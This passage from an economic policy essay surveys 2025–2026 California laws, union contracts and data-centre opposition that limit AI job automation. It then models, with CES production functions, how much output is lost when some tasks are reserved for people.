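The best known, SB 947, restricts how employers use AI to manage workers. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, partly because he thought its notice requirements were unfocused, according to the law firm Crowell. The new law takes effect in July 2027 and covers employers of any size. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the decision against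 other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. Each violation carries a $500 penalty, and a union contract can waive the law if it provides its own protections.

SB 947 doesn't stop an employer from replacing a worker with AI. A company could dismiss its whole accounts department and use software instead, as long as people made the decision. The law's requirement that someone review the file does preserve a little work for managers.

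AB 1979 comes closer to reserving work for licensed professionals. Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices may not let AI "independently perform any clinical function" that the law requires a licensed person to perform, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). They also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work, and a licensed professional must remain free to overrule the AI's advice. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), would have gone further by banning AI for any activity that needs a clinician's professional judgment. That could have covered software that helps a doctor read a scan.

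The final version ties the ban to existing licensing law. If California let nurses' aides or software do more, the ban would shrink automatically. Until then, a Californian clinic can't copy Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor.

Two California education laws reserve whole jobs for people. AB 2148, which Newsom signed in June, requires public school employees and contractors working in public schools to be natural persons. This covers teachers, principals, counsellors and nurses, among others, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026). SB 928, signed in August, requires the instructor responsible for any California State University course to be a person, and applies the same rule to librarians, counsellors and coaches. Staff may still use AI to help them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026).

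These laws passed easily because hardly anyone was trying to do what they forbid. AB 2148 passed the two chambers 76–0 and 37–0, according to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), but only after legislators had removed a provision letting teachers refuse to use educational technology. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* reports few examples of the university trying to replace lecturers. The bill's author was alarmed by a $17 million contract to give ChatGPT to every student and employee, which the university had signed without the faculty's consent, according to a California Legislature analysis. Technology has replaced every teacher at two private schools in the state, according to the teachers' union CFT, but AB 2148 doesn't apply to those schools.

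| Law | What it does | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person must check dismissals and discipline based mainly on AI | Controls how employers use AI |
| AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions | Controls how employers use AI |
| SB 951 | Mass-layoff notices must say when AI is a substantial cause | Disclosure |
| AB 1609 | Businesses must provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request | Reserves work that customers ask for |
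| AB 1979 | AI may not perform licensed clinical functions alone | Reserves work already under licence |
| SB 928 | State university faculty must be people | Reserves jobs |
| AB 2148 | Public school staff and contractors must be people | Reserves jobs |

The customer service law, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists among its victories, may affect ordinary businesses more than the laws on teaching. The number of human agents a company needs will depend on how many callers ask for one. If one caller in ten does, roughly a tenth of the work stays with people. The law therefore protects jobs only as long as customers prefer to deal with a person, and Friis and Riley expect that kind of resistance to fade.

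Newsom refused some of what the unions wanted. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI and another to make public employers give unions 45 days' notice before adopting AI that affects their members. Merchant, a journalist sympathetic to the unions, says technology companies lobbied heavily and legislators weakened several bills to get them passed. One new law gives local news outlets a tax credit of up to $20,000 for each full-time reporter, so an outlet that replaces a reporter with AI loses the credit for that position.

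### Laws that make employers disclose AI layoffs

California's SB 951 was weakened considerably on its way to the governor. The spring draft (California Senate, *SB 951*, 2026) would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before displacing workers with AI and banned them from discharging those workers during that time. Employers would also have had to report when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI.

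The enacted law adds a few lines to the notice that employers already had to send 60 days before a mass layoff. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now state how many jobs will be cut, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. The state will publish quarterly totals. The rules apply only to workplaces with at least 75 staff and to layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). An employer that lets 40 people go, or doesn't replace those who leave, doesn't have to report anything. For hiring halts, the law requires only a government study, due by January 2028.

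Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has included a question about automation, a simpler version of what California asks. Almost no company answered yes in the first year. Employers may have been telling the truth, but they have little to gain from disclosing in a government filing what they are happy to tell investors. California's request for more detail could make vague answers harder to give, but it also gives employers more reason to say that AI wasn't a substantial cause.

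Disclosure could replace Challenger's count with more reliable official figures, though it doesn't prevent layoffs. The figures might help either side. If they stay very low, legislators will have less reason to restrict AI, but if they climb quickly, unions will have a much stronger case for the provisions they lost this year.

### Union contracts and factory robots

Unions can sometimes win protections from employers that they can't get from legislators. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under their contract, AI can't count as a writer and a studio can't make a writer use it. The contract also requires studios to hire a minimum number of writers for most television series. That clause may protect more work than the ones on AI, because without it a studio could comply with them while employing only one writer, who uses AI.

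The East Coast dockers' ban on fully automated equipment remains unusual. Other unions have asked for notice or money. Las Vegas hotel workers won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology displaces them. The union contract at the news company Politico required 60 days' notice of new AI tools and human oversight of them. An arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that Politico had broken both promises, so such clauses can be enforced, though usually after the employer has started using the tool.

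Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. The proportion is much lower in finance and most office work, where AI is most useful and workers worry about it most. These workers could organise, as the Massachusetts app drivers did, but few have yet.

Opposition to robots in factories has been strongest where unions are powerful. In January 2026 Hyundai announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its car factory in Georgia from 2028. Hyundai's union in South Korea replied that no such robot would enter the Korean plants without the union's agreement. South Korea already has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so the union isn't hostile to machines in general. But those robots weld and paint in fixed positions and leave the assembly to people, while a humanoid robot might do the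 assembly too.

The Georgia factory has no union, so Hyundai can develop and test the robots there whatever its Korean workers decide. If the robots are much cheaper, the company could move production to Georgia, and the Korean union would have to choose between accepting robots and losing the work. It might then settle for job guarantees, as the West Coast dockers did.

### Opposition to data centres

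Opposition to data centres has physically stopped more than any other kind of opposition. Residents object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and the prospect of higher electricity bills. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and the council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project the same month. Other cities and counties have since passed moratoria. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections.

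Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of investment blocked or delayed by such opposition by early 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of this investment was delayed rather than blocked. American spending on data centres and their equipment has since reached about $840 billion a year, so $98 billion is about six weeks of spending. A developer refused in one county can usually try another.

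A local ban on data centres also does nothing to limit local AI automation, because a law firm in Tucson can use AI running in Virginia or Texas. To slow automation, opponents would have to restrict building in so many places that computing became scarce and expensive everywhere. This would affect every use of AI at once, including uses that no licensing board or union could reach. Residents who fight data centres could then end up protecting more office jobs than SB 947 does, though most of them probably aren't trying to save those jobs.

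### Proposals in Congress

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed measures on AI and jobs. In November 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and unfilled jobs caused by AI. Reporting unfilled jobs would cover the hiring halts that California left out. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, proposing a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and calling in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres.

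California has passed laws to protect workers from AI risks, but the White House has promoted a voluntary accord instead. President Trump announced in late September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed the accord to "self-police" AI development, according to Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom criticised him for failing to get comprehensive federal rules passed. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on state AI laws, would not override California's rules on dismissals, clinics and schools.

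The new Democratic majorities in Congress make a disclosure law more likely. A tax on automation or a national moratorium would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### How much work the opposition has protected

The laws and contracts of the past three years have stopped very little AI automation that employers were ready to carry out. Outside transport, the clearest exceptions are AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada and unsupervised AI in California clinics. The laws on teachers and lecturers are precautionary. They could matter a great deal later, since California's public schools employ roughly 300,000 teachers and about as many other staff, together about 3% of the state's workers.

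AB 2148 doesn't set the number of teachers a school must have. Only other laws and union contracts on class size could stop a school district from putting one teacher in charge of a hundred pupils who learn from AI. The same goes for nurses. Since 2005, California has required hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on an ordinary ward. That rule has nothing to do with AI, but it probably reserves more hours of work for nurses than AB 1979 does.

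The new laws also follow public opinion fairly closely. Legislators have protected therapists, nurses and teachers, whose work involves the kind of care that Friis and Riley's respondents least wanted to hand to machines. They have done almost nothing for file clerks or cashiers, whom the respondents were most willing to replace. Private employers can still automate accounts, marketing, software and most other office work if they follow the ordinary rules on dismissal. Many of the workers most afraid of AI do these office jobs and have no licence or union, and so far they have gained little more than a right to be informed.

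## How much output is lost when some work is kept for people

California's new laws keep certain jobs for people and leave most office work open to machines. Other governments are more likely to copy these laws than to ban AI automation outright, so it matters how much output is lost under a partial restriction. The loss could be small or could be most of the output AI would add. It depends as much on whether more people can move into the reserved work as on how much work the laws reserve.

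### How a bottleneck works

Suppose two friends sell hot lunches. One chops vegetables all day and the other cooks. Then they get a machine that chops any quantity for free. If the friend who used to chop can also cook, they can sell twice as many lunches. Otherwise they sell about as many as before, however fast the machine is, because the cook was already busy all day. Cooking has become a bottleneck, the step that limits how many lunches they can sell.

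Free chopping might still help a little, because the cook could switch to stir-fries, which need more chopping and less time at the stove. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far such switching can go. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and chopping gets 10% cheaper relative to cooking, the friends will use about 5% more chopping for each hour of cooking. If σ is zero, the recipe can't change. As long as σ is below 1, a shortage of cooking puts a ceiling on how many lunches they can sell, however much chopping they have.

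### The gain if displaced workers can move

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the whole economy much like this kitchen, but with a very large number of tasks. Their production function is

Y = A(∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is productivity, and I_i is the work or other input that goes into task i. The integral adds up all the tasks. ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so an elasticity σ of 0.5 gives a ρ of −1. A more negative ρ means worse bottlenecks.

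Now suppose people keep a fraction f of the tasks and AI does the rest in unlimited amounts. The automated tasks then no longer hold anything back. Everyone who used to do them moves into the reserved tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much input as before. Output rises by the factor

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

When ρ is −1, this equals 1/f². Output rises 100-fold if people keep 10% of tasks, as mentioned earlier, and 4-fold if they keep half.

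These are one-time rises, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A 100-fold rise over 20 years is growth of 26% a year, and a 4-fold rise over the same period is 7%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the rise could be too slow for growth ever to become explosive, and they consider this argument weaker than their others.

### The gain if nobody can move

The hundredfold rise requires nine in ten workers to move from their old tasks to reserved ones. If the reserved work were medicine, teaching and law, the country would need ten times as many doctors, teachers and lawyers. An American doctor trains for at least 11 years after high school, and an accountant who has lost their job may not want to start that training or may not be admitted.

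If licences or skills keep everyone out, each reserved task gets only as much input as before. Erdil and Besiroglu don't work out this case, but it follows from their production function. The automated tasks drop out of the sum, the reserved ones contribute f × I^ρ, and output therefore rises by

f^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −1, the maximum rise in output is 1/f. Keeping 10% of tasks for people limits the rise to 10-fold instead of 100-fold, and keeping half limits it to 2-fold instead of 4-fold.

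| Share of tasks kept for people | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400-fold | 20-fold | 72-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 4-fold | 7.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold |

Whatever the elasticity, output is 1/f times as high if workers can move as it is if they can't. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output rises at least tenfold when people keep a tenth of tasks, however severe the bottlenecks, because ten times as many people are doing the reserved work. Yet they suggest that a ρ below −2 would block massive increases in output. Their conclusion therefore depends more on the assumption that workers can move than on their choice of ρ.

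Actual output would probably fall between the two cases. It would be twice the "nobody moves" figure if twice as many people did the reserved tasks, or if the same people got twice as much done with AI's help. Many existing rules allow such help. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, a 44% cut in readings meant that each radiologist could cover nearly 1.8 times as many patients.

Licensing may now reserve about 7% to 17% of American work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output could rise only twofold to threefold if the licensed occupations added no workers and kept working as they do now. If all displaced workers could join those occupations, output could rise 13-fold to 45-fold.

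### The same formula in Jones and Tonetti

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach much smaller numbers with nearly the same production function. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of output, "assuming no other changes". Output would rise by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the "nobody moves" formula in different notation. Since σ/(1−σ) equals −1/ρ, the two formulas agree for every value of ρ when s = 1−f, and both reduce to 1/(1−s) when ρ is −1. In practice, they differ because Jones and Tonetti measure the automated work by its share of output, which national accounts record, while Erdil and Besiroglu count tasks, and nobody can count tasks reliably. Licensed workers tend to earn more than average, so the work reserved for them is a larger share of output than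 of hours.

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, an unlimited free supply of it would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, this would raise GDP by 18%. If all the freed people and equipment could move into the remaining work, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, GDP would rise by nearly 80%.

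The choice of elasticity matters about as much. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti used in their January draft, the same automation of cognitive work raised GDP by 50%. By summer Jones had a still lower estimate, a 19% rise in GDP when AI replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

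### How severe the bottlenecks are

The case for severe bottlenecks starts from Baumol's cost disease, the reason childcare gets more expensive as an economy grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few things they do are so scarce.

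The history of computing supports the view that σ is below 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computers spread everywhere. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

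Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Businesses would now get roughly half as much output from the same labour and equipment. This is the closest thing to a historical estimate of the output lost to a broad restriction, but it is rough because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic". If σ were 0.1, the loss would be 57%.

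Researchers at Epoch AI think economists make too much of Baumol effects. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe simulations with the institute's growth model, GATE, which assumes a ρ of −0.65, or an elasticity of about 0.6. In these simulations, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive at 50% to 70%. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that investors are uncertain, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

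The size of the growth surge depends largely on how quickly AI is deployed. With their value of ρ, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks would raise output by about 70%, even if no workers moved to other tasks. If that increase took three years, growth would be 20% a year, but over 20 years it would add less than 3 percentage points a year. Licensing and slow reorganisation can therefore prevent the surge even if no task is permanently reserved for people.

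GATE also fits the present badly. Its default settings predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They list expected regulation among the possible reasons why investors spent so much less. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that a single planner in the model chooses all investment for the good of consumers. This planner faces no licensing boards or unions. Explosive growth still occurred under the pessimistic settings, but only around the point of full automation, which a law that reserves tasks for people would prevent.

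Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly attack the assumption that people will keep doing the bottleneck tasks. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the slow tasks too, and predicts that general-purpose robots will do them around 2030. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that the model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, when inventors would have the strongest reason to work on whichever tasks were holding back the rest. It also objects that the model leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

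These are good objections to a forecast based on what machines can't do. They are weaker against one based on legal restrictions, because a better robot doesn't remove a bottleneck if the law forbids its use. Inventors could still help people in reserved jobs work faster, and firms could redesign products to need less reserved work.

### Why the estimates may not hold

Nobody has measured σ or ρ in an economy where machines do nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu base their range of −1.2 to −0.14 for ρ on studies of how easily American firms replace labour with capital (equipment, buildings and software). Jones and Tonetti argue that such studies overstate σ because they include two responses to higher wages. A firm can buy more equipment for the tasks its machines already do, or it can give the machines new tasks, but only the first response should count towards σ. Jones and Tonetti settle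 on a σ of 0.3, which is a ρ of about −2.3.

Both papers' formulas assume that an elasticity taken from ordinary conditions would still hold if machine work became thousands of times cheaper. Between 1950 and 2023, firms responded to moderate changes in the cost of machines relative to wages, and the share of US business income that went to capital stayed between about a third and 42%.

The elasticity might rise, because a huge difference in cost would give people a strong reason to avoid the expensive step. A company facing high legal fees, for example, could use standard contracts that need no lawyer. But the elasticity might also fall, because people make the easy substitutions first. A hospital can replace some nursing time with sensors, but probably not all of it.

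The upper end of Erdil and Besiroglu's range for ρ, −0.14, gives an absurd result. Output would rise more than a millionfold even if people kept a tenth of all tasks and no other workers could move into them. They warn that treating AI as unlimited exaggerates the gains when ρ is close to zero. Chips, energy and land would run out long before output grew that much.

### A restriction costs more as AI improves

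With unlimited AI and no restrictions, output in these formulas would be infinite, so they can't show what fraction of it is lost to a restriction. A more useful calculation assumes AI could raise output by a finite amount if the law let it do everything. Suppose ρ is −1, the law keeps a tenth of tasks for people, and nobody can move into them. If AI could have doubled output without the restriction, the country loses 9% of the output it could have had. If AI could have raised output tenfold, the loss is 47%, and if a hundredfold, 91%.

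So the same law causes a greater loss of output as AI improves, which supports Shulman's expectation that pressure for repeal would build. But in the last case the country would be nine times as rich as before, and its voters might not mind much that it could have been a hundred times as rich. They might mind more if a rival had repealed its restrictions and had an economy 11 times the size of theirs.

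If displaced workers could move into the reserved tasks, the restriction would barely reduce output in the first two cases but would reduce it by 47% in the third. New Jersey, for example, loses little output by reserving petrol pumping for attendants, because almost anyone can learn the job in a day.

The formulas also imply that when AI's products are nearly free, almost all income goes to the people in the reserved tasks. If a tenth of workers hold those jobs and output rises tenfold, each of them earns 100 times as much as before, and everyone else earns nothing unless the government redistributes. If everyone could move into the reserved tasks, everyone would earn 100 times as much, so the people already there would lose nothing as a group by letting others in. But any one profession could raise its own pay by keeping its numbers down while the others grew. In practice, owners of land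 and chips would take some of this income.

### Which work the law reserves

The production function treats every task as equally hard to do without, but in real economies some tasks are easier to do without than others. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor rightly points out that factories can expand without dementia care. If the law reserved that care for people, it would stay scarce and expensive, but robots could still build more robots. Every new factory and data centre would have to wait for an electrician, however, if the law reserved electrical work for licensed electricians.

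The view that AI is too valuable to refuse is therefore compatible with reserving quite a lot of work for people. A country could keep human therapists, judges and primary school teachers and still become many times richer, particularly if AI helped them and more people could train for those jobs. If rules reserving such jobs survived, that would be poor evidence that resistance had stopped mass deployment.

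Resistance could limit growth without a full ban on AI. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and laws keep a quarter of tasks for workers who are hard to replace and whose number is hard to increase. Even with unlimited AI in all other tasks, output would rise by a total of only 80%, or about 3% a year over 20 years.

A government in that position could gain more by training people than by repealing rules. Doubling the number of people in the reserved jobs would double output, while opening half of the reserved tasks to AI would raise it by only about a third. Professional bodies that limit training places could therefore limit the gains from AI more than laws that require a person to do the work.
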